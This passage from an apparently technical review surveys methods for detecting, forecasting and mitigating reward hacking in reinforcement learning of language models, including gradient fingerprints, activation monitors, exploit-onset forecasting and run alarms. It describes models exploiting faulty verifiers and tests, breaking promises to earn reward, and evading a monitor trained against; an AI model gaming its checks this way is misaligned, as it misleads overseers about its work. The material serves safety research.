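To estimate this without retraining, they track $\Delta$, the change in the weights that the removal causes. It starts as a multiple of the sample's gradient. In later rounds, each step updates it by

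$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = A\,\Delta_{\text{old}} + B\,\Delta_{\text{start}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{start}}$ is the change at the start of the current round. The matrix $A$ gives the *optimisation effect*. Slightly different weights have slightly different gradients, so later steps can shrink or enlarge the original change. The matrix $B$ gives the *sampling effect*, which arises because a different policy produces different rollouts, and these lead to different updates.

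Liu, Tang and colleagues checked their estimates on two simulated walking robots by removing subsets of the data and retraining for two rounds. The table lists the rank correlations between predicted and actual effects.

| Estimate | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Simple dot products | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Optimisation effect only | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Optimisation and sampling effects | 0.19 | 0.22 |

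Following the effect through training clearly helped, but a correlation of 0.2 is still low. An influence ranking is accurate enough for choosing which rollouts to read, but it can't prove that any one of them caused a behaviour.

The sampling effect made almost no difference here. It might matter more for exploits, which spread because a policy that has learned one produces more rollouts containing it, and those rollouts reinforce it. Two rounds give that process little time. Liu, Tang and colleagues prove that the sampling effect stays relatively small under certain conditions, including a learning rate that shrinks over time, but they say this may not be true in every setting.

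Short-term and long-term influence can also have opposite signs. In a spacecraft-landing game, some samples that steadied the lander looked harmful over one round but were beneficial over several.

The researchers used the optimisation effect to filter data in windows of up to five rounds. They trained normally through a window, scored the samples, removed some of the worst, and trained again from the start of the window. On six control tasks, this method needed 42.8% fewer rollouts on average to match standard PPO. Scoring and retraining made each round take 62% to 128% longer, so on two of the six tasks the method took longer overall. On the toxicity task with GPT-Neo, it was more than three times as fast as standard training. At the same level of toxicity, its text was also more varied and no more repetitive, which makes it less likely that the model had found a degenerate way to get good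 scores from the classifier.

### Filtering rollouts by their agreement with good answers

Influence methods can also use worked answers as the target, so nobody has to name a suspicious component. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) does this with a method called I-PPO, which takes a validation set of questions with human-preferred solutions and calculates the gradient that would make those solutions more likely. I-PPO discards every rollout whose gradient points against this one, and gives the remaining rollouts more weight the more closely their gradients agree with it.

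The I-PPO experiments covered five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, tested on mathematics, physics and everyday reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, LLaMA-3-8B answered 55.7% of problems correctly with PPO and 68.3% with I-PPO. The smallest model improved from 40.3% to 46.1%. The error bars seem to come from repeated tests of one trained model, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. I-PPO also learns from the validation solutions, which ordinary PPO never uses, and this may account for part of the gain.

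Scoring took 0.12 seconds per rollout, or about a minute for a buffer of 512. Total training time still fell because the filter discarded more rollouts as training went on.

The most relevant result for someone looking for exploitation is that, among mathematics rollouts that reached the correct answer, the ones I-PPO discarded had flawed reasoning more often than the ones it kept. Shu and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the reasoning for false steps, nonsense and missing calculations, and a person agreed with its judgments on 93 of 100 sampled rollouts. I-PPO kept some flawed reasoning too, and it could easily keep an exploit that imitates the style of the worked solutions.

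### Gradient fingerprints

A rollout's gradient can also serve as a signature of how the model produced it. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, look for differences between the gradients of exploiting and honest rollouts. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the five layers of the network that change the internal representation most, and add a small set of extra weights to each.
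2. For each rollout, calculate the gradient that would make its text more likely, using only those extra weights.
3. Compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers with a fixed random projection, and scale the result to length one.
4. Sort these fingerprints into two clusters, and have an expert read the 16 rollouts nearest the centre of each.

The cluster with more honest rollouts is labelled honest, and each remaining rollout gets a score based on its distance from the two cluster centres. In the experiments, a strong language model served as the expert.

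In the tests, the mathematics and coding prompts contained a disguised hint that gave away the answer, and the logic questions were multiple choice, so a model could guess. For mathematics and coding, Wang and colleagues identified exploitation by replacing the correct hint with a wrong one. If the model's answer then became wrong, it had relied on the hint. For logic, GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning was sound.

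The reported scores are F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that are found. On logic and coding, fingerprints scored around 80%. A rival method, which cuts the reasoning short to see how early the model can give a rewarded answer, scored around 60%. A language model reading the reasoning scored around 40% on logic and 10% on coding. On mathematics, fingerprints scored 77% at step 5 and 67% at step 15.

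F1 is hard to interpret without knowing how common exploitation was. In one comparison from an early logic checkpoint, 226 of 258 answers were exploits. If exploits are the positive class, labeling every answer an exploit would give an F1 of 93%, higher than any of these methods scored.

Their training experiment is better evidence. They stopped each run before exploitation took over and sampled answers that earned the reward. They then used the fingerprints to remove suspected exploits and trained the model to imitate the remaining answers. The table shows accuracy once hints no longer help.

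| Training | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| No hints in the prompts | 48.4% | 36.5% |
| Hints, no intervention | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Stopped early | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Then imitation of random rewarded answers | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Then imitation of answers chosen by fingerprint | 37.1% | 23.3% |

The filter recovered only part of the lost accuracy, but it did better than random selection on both tasks.

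Splitting rollouts into two clusters works poorly when one kind of rollout is rare. On mathematics, F1 fell to 16% at step 20, when exploits made up 92% of rollouts, because the clustering method tends to produce groups of similar size. The same problem should occur when an exploit first emerges and appears in only one rollout out of 64. Wang and colleagues' earliest mathematics checkpoint was already well past that stage, with 109 exploits among 370 answers in one comparison.

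The labels can also be misleading. On coding, the expert model judged nearly all the sampled rollouts from the better cluster to be honest, but the honest share was only 55% to 59% in the test with wrong hints. The other cluster's share was about 9%, so the expert still picked the more honest cluster.

It is unclear how long the calculation takes. Wang and colleagues report a runtime of 2.8 minutes per sample, so 512 rollouts would take about a day. Shu and colleagues needed only 0.12 seconds for a similar calculation, so the 2.8 minutes may be for a whole set of samples.

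### A monitor built before the exploit appears

A classifier that reads the policy's activations takes much less compute to run than a gradient method, but building one normally requires examples of the policy exploiting the reward. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) built one without such examples. They used the coding environment from Golechha and colleagues' experiments, which has three loopholes. GPT-OSS-20B exploited the loopholes in 5 of 1,995 answers before training, and a later checkpoint exploited them in about half of its answers.

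Another language model wrote 1,035 solutions with reasoning. In 534 it used an exploit, in 247 it considered one but rejected it, and in 254 it solved the problem without mentioning any. Ustaomeroglu and Qu passed these texts through the original model and recorded its activations at one layer.

They then trained an encoder that turns the activations up to each token into a list of 128 numbers. The method, *Representational Effective Theory*, trains this list to predict its own next value, so that it captures where the reasoning is heading. They also trained the first number to indicate whether the current passage adopts or carries out an exploit, then froze the monitor and applied it to the later checkpoint.

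On 553 new answers from that checkpoint, exploiting tokens scored higher than honest ones 99.5% of the time (a token-level AUROC of 0.995). This figure excludes passages that only consider an exploit, which are the hardest to classify. To judge whole answers, Ustaomeroglu and Qu flagged any with at least 20 tokens scoring above 0.7. This rule caught all 278 exploiting answers and wrongly flagged 14 of the 275 others. They chose the rule after looking at some of the later checkpoint's outputs, so one fixed in advance might do slightly worse.

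Ten of the 14 false alarms contained passages about exploits. In one, the model committed to an exploit but ran out of space before writing its answer. In several others, it proposed an exploit and then dropped it. At least one contained exploit code that the labelling rules had missed. The remaining four mostly discussed shortcuts or placeholder answers. A developer would probably want to see many of these false alarms anyway.

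False alarms matter more while an exploit is rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 rollouts contain the exploit, and the monitor catches them all but also flags 5% of the rest, as it did here. It would flag about 550 rollouts, and only 9% of those would contain the exploit. Combining the flags with influence scores could shorten the list.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared the monitor with two simpler ones trained on the same text and activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations at each token, and a difference-of-means score measures how far the activations lie along the line from the average honest state to the average exploiting state. The more complex monitor detected exploits better than both, for single tokens and for whole answers.

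The full monitor had no clear advantage over the linear probe when the researchers used them to guide training. They took reward away from flagged tokens and withheld the bonus for passing the tests from heavily flagged answers. Over 720 steps and three random seeds, this kept exploitation near zero and raised the share of problems solved honestly with either monitor. Training the policy directly to lower the monitor's score worked less well, and the monitor eventually stopped flagging exploitation.

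Locating the exploit within an answer lets a developer penalise only that passage and not the honest analysis around it.

### Exploits that nobody anticipated

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on a component | A gradient for each rollout, plus reference scores to tell exploits from improvements | Exploits that also fool the reference judge |
| I-PPO | A gradient for each rollout, plus good worked answers | Exploits that resemble the worked answers |
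| Gradient fingerprints | A gradient for each rollout, plus verdicts on 32 of them | Very rare or nearly universal exploits, and any that the expert doesn't recognise |
| Prepared activation monitor | Activations, plus synthetic examples of exploits | Exploits unlike the examples |

The activation monitor depends most on people anticipating the exploits, since its synthetic examples showed the same three kinds that the later model used. In another experiment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu used the monitor's score to adjust the model's activations as it wrote. The number of answers with these exploits in the final code fell from 24 of 64 to none. But some answers still contained outputs prepared in advance for the tests, which is a different kind of cheating, and at one setting such an answer passed. A version of the encoder trained without labels also separated problem solving from reasoning about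 the tests. It might help with unfamiliar exploits, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu have not tested it as a monitor.

Ranking rollouts by influence doesn't require a description of the exploit. If a reward component rises for an unknown reason, the rollouts that contribute to the rise will tend to rank highly. The ranking can't show whether those rollouts are exploits. That takes a separate judge, and I-PPO's worked answers are only a partial substitute for one.

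Because of these differences, it makes sense to run an activation monitor on every rollout and compute influence estimates only for batches in which a component or feature is rising without explanation. If the most influential rollouts score poorly with the reference judge and the monitor hasn't flagged them, they may contain a new exploit, and someone should read them before the next update.

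## Forecasting exploitation before it becomes common

An exploit is easiest to remove while it appears in very few rollouts, but a monitor has few examples to detect at that stage. Forecasting methods use earlier signs: how often the policy already produces the exploit, what the policy has learned about its reward, and the outcomes of similar training runs.

### The arithmetic of growth

Under the idealised update used earlier for matched comparisons, a trait's log-odds rise at a rate equal to its uplift in reward. Suppose an exploit initially appears in 0.01% of rollouts and each step adds 0.1 to its log-odds.

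| Share of rollouts | Log-odds | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −9.2 | 0 |
| 0.1% | −6.9 | 23 |
| 1% | −4.6 | 46 |
| 10% | −2.2 | 70 |
| 50% | 0 | 92 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 114 |

The exploit takes 92 steps to reach 50%, and it is below 1% for half of them. A plot of the percentage looks flat for most of that time and then rises sharply. Plotting the log-odds instead gives a straight line, which is much easier to extrapolate.

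When an exploit is rare, chance strongly affects when training starts to reinforce it, because training can't reinforce behavior the policy hasn't produced. If an exploit appears in 0.01% of rollouts, a batch of 1,024 has about a 10% chance of containing it. If the rate stayed there, about one run in eight would get through its first 20 batches without an example. Onset can therefore differ widely between runs with identical settings. A developer would need to see no examples in about 30,000 rollouts to be 95% confident that the exploit's rate is below 0.01%.

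An older worry is that exploitation arrives with no visible trend. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed rewards for tasks such as traffic control, and in four cases the true reward dropped suddenly. However, these drops appeared between smaller and larger networks, not during a single training run.

### Rare exploits grow more slowly

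A constant gain of 0.1 per step probably overestimates how fast a very rare exploit grows. The two-class model of GRPO in *Rate or Fate?* multiplies the growth rate of an output's log-odds by an extra factor of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the output's share of rollouts. If an exploit's lead in average advantage stays constant, its log-odds rise 2,500 times more slowly at a share of 0.01% than at 50%. An exploit that starts at 0.01% spends about 99% of the time before it becomes common at a share below 1%, and halving its starting share doubles that time. An exploit with a starting probability of zero never grows.

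The AI company Prime Intellect measured this directly in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), where a model with 1 billion parameters wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward for using one particular word. The last column below, calculated from the other two, gives the average gain in log-odds.

| Rewarded word | Starting share | Steps to 50% | Gain per step |
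|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 |

Use of the rarer words grew more slowly, but the slowdown was much milder than the two-class model predicts. The table has only one run per word, and the three lowest shares seem to come from three, two and one occurrences in 640 stories, so their order could be partly luck. Still, rarity delayed these exploits without preventing them, since even "Tuesday" appeared in close to half of all stories by step 100.

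### When wrong answers gain on right ones

An exploit also has to compete with right answers. According to *Rate or Fate?*, wrong answers as a class die out as long as the verifier passes right answers more often than wrong ones, and the verifier's errors only slow this down. This is reassuring if the errors are random, but a kind of wrong answer that the verifier passes every time gets as much reward as a right one.

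Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out what happens then. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks.) They divide answers into correct ones ($G$), hacks that the verifier wrongly accepts ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$), and assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. Let $p$ be the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are hacks. If training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, the log-odds $z = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$ change at the rate

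$$\dot{z} = p(1-p)\Big[(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2\Big]$$

Here $s_G$ is the gradient of the log-probability of giving a correct answer, and $s_H$ and $s_N$ are the corresponding gradients for hacks and rejected answers. Hacks become more likely relative to correct answers whenever the bracketed expression is positive.

The second term in the bracket, *hack bias*, is never negative. It grows with $q$ because more of the update reinforces hacks when more of the accepted answers are hacks. The first term, *leakage*, can have either sign. It is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct ones.

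If the policy had just one parameter for each of the three kinds of answer, the bracket would equal $2q - 1$, so hacks would gain only if they already made up more than half of the accepted answers. The threshold can be lower in a real network, because every prompt reinforces a trick that works on all of them, while correct answers to different prompts may have much less in common.

In one experiment, Moya and colleagues had a small language model replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were right. The model first learned from a set of examples in which 30% were correct answers, 30% were hacks and 40% were rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

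A faulty verifier doesn't always produce this kind of growth. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained three small coding models for 400 steps on 250 Python problems with about three tests each. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions to each problem and counted how many passed those tests but failed a larger set of about 105. These counts predicted quite well which problems would later give reward to failing programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But the share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set stayed flat in two models and fell in the third.

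The growth condition suggests why. In the most common group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there was no single trick for training to reinforce. Where correct programs also passed, wrong ones had no advantage. A developer who finds that a verifier accepts wrong answers should check whether those answers have anything in common.

### Which exploit comes first

If a verifier has several loopholes, it is useful to know which one the policy will find first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, predict this from a quantity they call *exposure*:

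$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of rollouts per step, $\hat{p}$ is how often the starting policy produces the exploit, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge accepts it. Their product, the exposure, is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. With 256 rollouts, an exploit that appears in 2% of them and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. One that appears in 0.5% and that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 1.2, so the first should become the dominant exploit.

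Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with small judge models that compare the policy's answer with a reference answer. Some of these judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct. The untrained policy wrote such things only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on data containing 14 such patterns in varying amounts.

Exploitation began in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to take off had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six and the highest starting frequency in only two. In six further runs with just two patterns, the one with the higher exposure was always the first to take off. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off within 300 steps.

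The time to onset was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so doubling the exposure roughly halved it, as the two-class model predicts for rare exploits. Under a constant gain of 0.1 per step, doubling the starting frequency would make onset only seven steps earlier.

Exposure describes the starting policy and does not predict what happens after the first exploit spreads. In several runs, a second pattern, which fooled the judge more often, later overtook the first. A developer who blocks the first exploit should recalculate the exposures of the others. Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern in four runs, and the recorded predictions of which pattern would take over were correct in three of them.

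All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On such problems, an exploit is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so it gets a very large advantage. Its advantage is smaller on easy problems, where many correct answers earn the same reward.

Prime Intellect found a similar effect when it combined a hidden reward for the word "silver" with a score for following writing instructions. The word appeared in half of all answers after 38 steps when the model got credit only for following every instruction, which it could almost never do. With partial credit, which let the model improve steadily, this took 58 steps, or 77 with somewhat easier instructions. It took only 47 steps when the instructions were so easy that the model followed them from the start. This is probably because the bonus for "silver" was added to the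 task score, so using the word still raised the reward once the task was solved, whereas in Lyu and colleagues' runs an exploit could never earn more than a right answer.

### PRIME: what the policy knows about its reward

A policy may learn how its reward can go wrong before it acts on that knowledge. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, call this knowledge PRIME, after the paper's title, and measure it as three abilities:

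- *Correctness self-assessment* is judging whether a solution really solves the problem.
- *Proxy recognition* is predicting whether an incomplete test suite would accept it.
- *Exploit reasoning* is explaining how a solution could pass the tests without solving the problem.

The main experiment used GRPO to train a coding model with 14 billion parameters on programming-contest problems. The proxy reward came from an incomplete test suite with three loopholes, one of which let a program return an object that compares as equal to anything. A complete test suite was the reference. At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues showed the model the same problems and solutions and asked it one question about each ability. Two judge models scored its replies from 0 to 5.

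Correctness self-assessment passed a set threshold at about step 27, proxy recognition at 47 and exploit reasoning at 103. Sustained hacking began at about step 164, the first of two consecutive evaluations in which at least 25% of rollouts were hacks. Improvement in the first two abilities is probably a weak warning by itself, since a model learning to program could also get better at judging programs.

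The combined score is more specific: it is the share of a fixed set of known hacks for which the model scores at least 4 on all three questions. It passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. Beigi and colleagues call 0.35 a descriptive threshold, so a threshold chosen before the run might give a different lead time.

They also took 200 checkpoints from before the onset of hacking and grouped them by combined score and current hack rate. The table shows each group's hack rate 20 steps later.

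| Combined score | Hack rate now below 5% | Now 5% to 15% | Now 15% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

A checkpoint with few hacks and a high score was more likely to get worse than one with many hacks and a low score. This is the best evidence that the score provides information that hack counts don't. But the comparison uses only the current hack rate, not its trend. A rise from 5% to 37% in 20 steps is an average gain of 0.12 in log-odds per step, and a developer might have been able to extrapolate that rise from earlier hack counts.

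The score also needs calibrating for each model. Among the models tested, an instruction-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters ended with the highest score, 0.82, but hacked less than other tuned models with lower scores.

### Changing the reward partway through

Beigi and colleagues made copies of the model at about step 180, when 40% of rollouts were hacks, and continued training each copy with a different reward.

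With two of the three loopholes closed, the model moved to the remaining one. After 60 steps, it exploited that loophole in 49% to 61% of rollouts, depending on which one was open. The model's ability to explain the loophole rose 12 to 17 steps before its rate of exploiting it did, a much shorter warning than in the original run.

Training on the reference reward instead cut hacking from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and eventually to 3%. The combined score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps, the researchers restored the faulty reward, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Part of this speed must come from the higher starting rate, since an exploit at 3% is already past the slowest stage of growth.

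Random rewards, by contrast, lowered the score from 0.74 to around 0.15, the level of an honest model. A high score therefore shows that the policy could exploit the reward, whether or not it currently does. After a repair, an alarm based on the score would keep sounding even if hacking had almost stopped. But the quick relapse suggests that the developer shouldn't ignore the alarm.

Beigi and colleagues also looked for the three abilities in the model's activations. For each ability, they computed the direction between the mean activations for low-scoring and high-scoring examples. The abilities appeared along these directions at about steps 22, 43 and 96, slightly earlier than in the model's replies. Removing the directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, so the directions probably contribute to hacking.

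This signal could not have served as a live alarm, because the directions were not available at step 22. The researchers computed them from the checkpoint at step 200, after hacking had become common, and then applied them to earlier checkpoints. A developer might reuse directions from a previous run, but would first have to test whether they work in the new one.

### Estimating rates too low to observe

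*Importance sampling* is a standard way to estimate the probability of a rare event. It makes the event more common, counts how often it happens, and then corrects for the change. In 2026, EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, tried this on coding exploits. It had another model write the opening words of the reasoning, then let the model under study continue. For one problem, the estimated probability of an exploit is

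$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

where $y_i$ is the opening used in attempt $i$, and $E_i$ is 1 if that attempt ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise. The opening has probability $p(y_i)$ under the studied model and $q(y_i)$ under the model that wrote it. Suppose the second model writes a certain opening once in a thousand attempts and the studied model would write it once in a million. Each exploit that follows then counts as only a thousandth. If half of the attempts with such openings end in exploits, the estimate is 0.05%.

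The openings must lead to exploits and be something the studied model might plausibly write. EleutherAI's method, *reasoning interpolation*, fine-tunes a copy of the studied model on exploits with no reasoning attached. When the copy then reasons before answering, its reasoning tends to lead to an exploit in a style close to the original model's. Early in training, the copy's five-word openings led to exploits 4.1% of the time. Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 were much less natural to the studied model and led to exploits only 0.5% of the time.

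Even so, the estimates were far too low early on:

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Rate found by direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were off by two to five orders of magnitude. At checkpoint 76, the estimated probability was above 100%, which can happen when a few attempts have very large weights.

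The method missed the most common route to an early exploit. Of 56 exploits found by direct sampling at checkpoint 15, 62.5% had no exploit-related words in their reasoning and looked like accidents, whereas the copied model's openings contained deliberate reasoning about exploits. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes the general problem that importance sampling will probably fail if examples of the behaviour are hard to find. The paper instead fits a distribution to a model's activations and calculates the probability from that, but only for a single output token rather than a whole program.

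The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI used the slope over the first few checkpoints to predict which types of exploit would later exceed 10% of answers. Ranking by slope put all six that did above all ten that did not. A random ranking would do this about once in 8,000 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the test was easy, because eight of the ten negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data and only two from the model that was learning to exploit.

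That model also learned by supervised fine-tuning on examples of exploits rather than by reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning supplies examples at every step, so it skips the stage when the model has to find an exploit by chance. EleutherAI had tried reinforcement learning first, but its *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. It is therefore unknown whether the slope would forecast exploitation in a real run.

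### SimHack: simulating a run before starting it

A developer can use several past runs that went wrong to predict the next one. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) describes a simulator that predicts onset, defined as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks.

For every training prompt, the simulator keeps three probabilities: that the policy's answer is correct, a hack or something else. At each step it draws imaginary rollouts from these probabilities and then updates them. In simplified form, the update is

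$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the table of probabilities for all prompts, $B_t$ is the batch of imaginary rollouts, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies on a prompt. The term $\beta$ adds new ones, so a hack on one prompt can make hacking more likely on another. The simulator learns both from real runs. The full version applies the update to changes in log-odds, which keeps the probabilities valid. Simulating the same plan 100 times gives a range of onset times.

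Deng and colleagues collected 325 runs on programming problems, covering 33 training plans and more than 19 million rollouts. In most of these runs, the policy could earn full reward by writing its own tests. For the main evaluation, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted the onset of exploitation in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight plans that differed in prompt order, learning rate and number of rollouts per prompt.

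| | SimHack | Five real runs of the same plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across plans | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss for the 20th percentile of onset | 7.9% | 8.3% |

A simulator can beat real runs of the plan it is predicting because the test compared each prediction with the median of five other real runs, which is noisy when onset varies this much, while SimHack can average over 100 simulations. One of the eight plans had an error of exactly zero for both methods, probably because its runs never reached onset and so all received the final step as their value. Without that plan, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

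SimHack had almost no advantage in predicting the 20th percentile, the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset. A developer who wants to stop safely before hacking takes over needs that figure more than the median.

The simulator can also compare plans before anyone runs them. Deng and colleagues designed several prompt orders by hand, used SimHack to choose four, and then used those four in actual training runs. Their average onset was 96.6% later than that of four standard orders, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before onset. The researchers ran only the designs that SimHack favoured, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from SimHack's selection and how much from the designs themselves.

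Hacking began relatively early when easy problems came first, possibly because the hard ones, where correct answers are scarce, came last. More rollouts per prompt also made hacking start earlier, as expected if a rare hack first has to appear by chance. A higher hack rate before training did not reliably mean an earlier start.

The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and one run of the larger model takes about 49, so the reference runs save compute once a developer wants to compare three or more plans. Measuring the larger model's starting behaviour takes additional compute. Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, about a million in total, while an average run in their collection produced around 60,000 answers.

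### Does the policy aim at its grader?

A policy that has learned to pursue whatever earns reward might exploit loopholes it has never seen. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests for this tendency by fine-tuning two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents. One copy learns that its grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learns the reverse. If the copies behave differently, the model is following its beliefs about the grader.

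They applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from before any safety training. In one test, the model had to break a promise to finish a coding task. A late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. In a separate test of coding style, training another model to hack its reward increased the gap between the two copies from 33 to 86 percentage points. The study doesn't test whether a growing gap predicts when an exploit will appear, so for now the gap measures only general risk.

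### What each method has to know beforehand

Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can detect hacks from the training record alone (the prompts, rollouts, verdicts and gradients). If the verifier accepts an answer, the record looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Every forecast therefore depends on outside knowledge of what counts as an exploit.

| Method | What it needs | What it predicts |
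|---|---|---|
| Growth arithmetic | A detector for the exploit, and enough rollouts to measure its share more than once | When a visible exploit will become common |
| Exposure | A list of possible exploits, with the policy's rate and the judge's acceptance rate for each | Which exploit will take off first |
| Combined PRIME score | A set of known hacks, and an earlier run for calibration | The hack rate some 20 to 60 steps ahead |
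| Reasoning interpolation | Examples of exploits to train the copy, and a test that recognises success | Which exploits are becoming more likely |
| SimHack | A hack detector, and earlier runs on the same prompts and loophole | The range of onset times for a new plan |

Exposure is a good starting point because it takes the least compute and needs no training run. Growth arithmetic can replace it once the exploit appears often enough to count. SimHack suits a developer who trains repeatedly in the same environment. The PRIME score takes more compute at each checkpoint, but it can give a warning while the hack rate is still low.

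None of these methods has forecast a kind of exploit that nobody had listed. The most encouraging result is from PRIME, whose activation directions still separated high-scoring from low-scoring examples with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86 when one family of exploits was held out. But all three families attacked the same test suite, so a very different kind of exploit could still go unnoticed until the proxy and reference rewards begin to diverge.

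## Setting alarms during a run and acting on them

Measures of exploitation help only if someone computes them in time and has decided beforehand what to do about a bad result. The most informative measures usually take the most resources, so it makes sense to run the less demanding ones at every step and use their results to decide when to run the rest.

### What to compute and when

| When | What to compute | What it takes |
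|---|---|---|
| Every step | Average of each component, selection shares, log-odds of known exploits, share of rollouts flagged by a cheap monitor | Numbers the training program already has, plus a text search or an activation monitor |
| Every 20 to 50 steps | Reference reward, accounting shares, exploitation rate, feature scorecard, share of outliers | Fresh answers to a few hundred fixed prompts, and a strong judge |
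| On suspicion | Matched and edited outputs, influence of single rollouts, a rerun without the suspected component | People's time, a gradient for each rollout, or a second training run |

The reference judge will probably account for most of the cost at checkpoints. Suppose it costs 20 times as much per answer as the training judge, as in the Rubric Dropout experiments, and grades 300 answers every 25 steps. In a run with 256 rollouts per step, these checks almost double the total cost of judging. With 25,000 rollouts per step, they add only about 1%, because the number of answers a developer needs to check doesn't grow with the batch.

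Some of these tools take time to build, so a developer who waits for an alarm before training a sparse autoencoder or writing synthetic exploits won't have them in time.

### When to pause

The clearest reason to pause a run is that one component's share of the gain keeps rising while the reference reward is flat or falling. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) give a good example in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, where they trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write short biographies. The reward was the sum of scores for detail (the number of checkable claims, up to 15), correctness (the share of claims that a Wikipedia article supports) and quality, minus a small penalty for very simple sentences. In one version, detail counted double. The table shows averages on test prompts over ten runs of each kind of training.

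| | Before training | After training with detail counted double | After training with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Quality | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

With detail counted double, the reward rose from 1.26 to 2.42. Detail had an accounting share of 114%, and correctness and quality both fell. Multiplying the averages suggests that supported claims in a typical biography went from about one to fewer than two, while unsupported claims went from three or four to 13.

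Rescoring the same biographies with equal weights would not have raised an alarm, because that total also rose, from 0.96 to 1.46. An alarm therefore needs to trigger on a fall in any component that matters on its own, as well as on a gap between two totals.

Other combinations call for different responses:

| What the logs show while the reward rises | What to do |
|---|---|
| One component or feature dominates the gain, and the reference reward is flat or falling | Pause, and read the rollouts that gained most |
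| One component dominates, and the reference reward rises to match | Continue |
| The reference reward is flat or falling, and no component or feature stands out | Pause, and rank rollouts by influence |
| A known exploit is still below 1%, but its log-odds are climbing steadily | Continue for now, and repair the reward before the exploit becomes common |
| The monitor flags more rollouts, but reviewers find them honest | Continue, and recalibrate the monitor |

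The reference reward is noisy, so "flat" needs a definition. If the change in reference reward between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.3 across 300 prompts, the average change has a standard error of 0.017 and a 95% interval of about ±0.034. A measured gain of 0.01 could then be a small loss or a gain of 0.04. If both rewards use the same scale, a workable rule is to raise the alarm when the top of this interval is less than half the gain in proxy reward.

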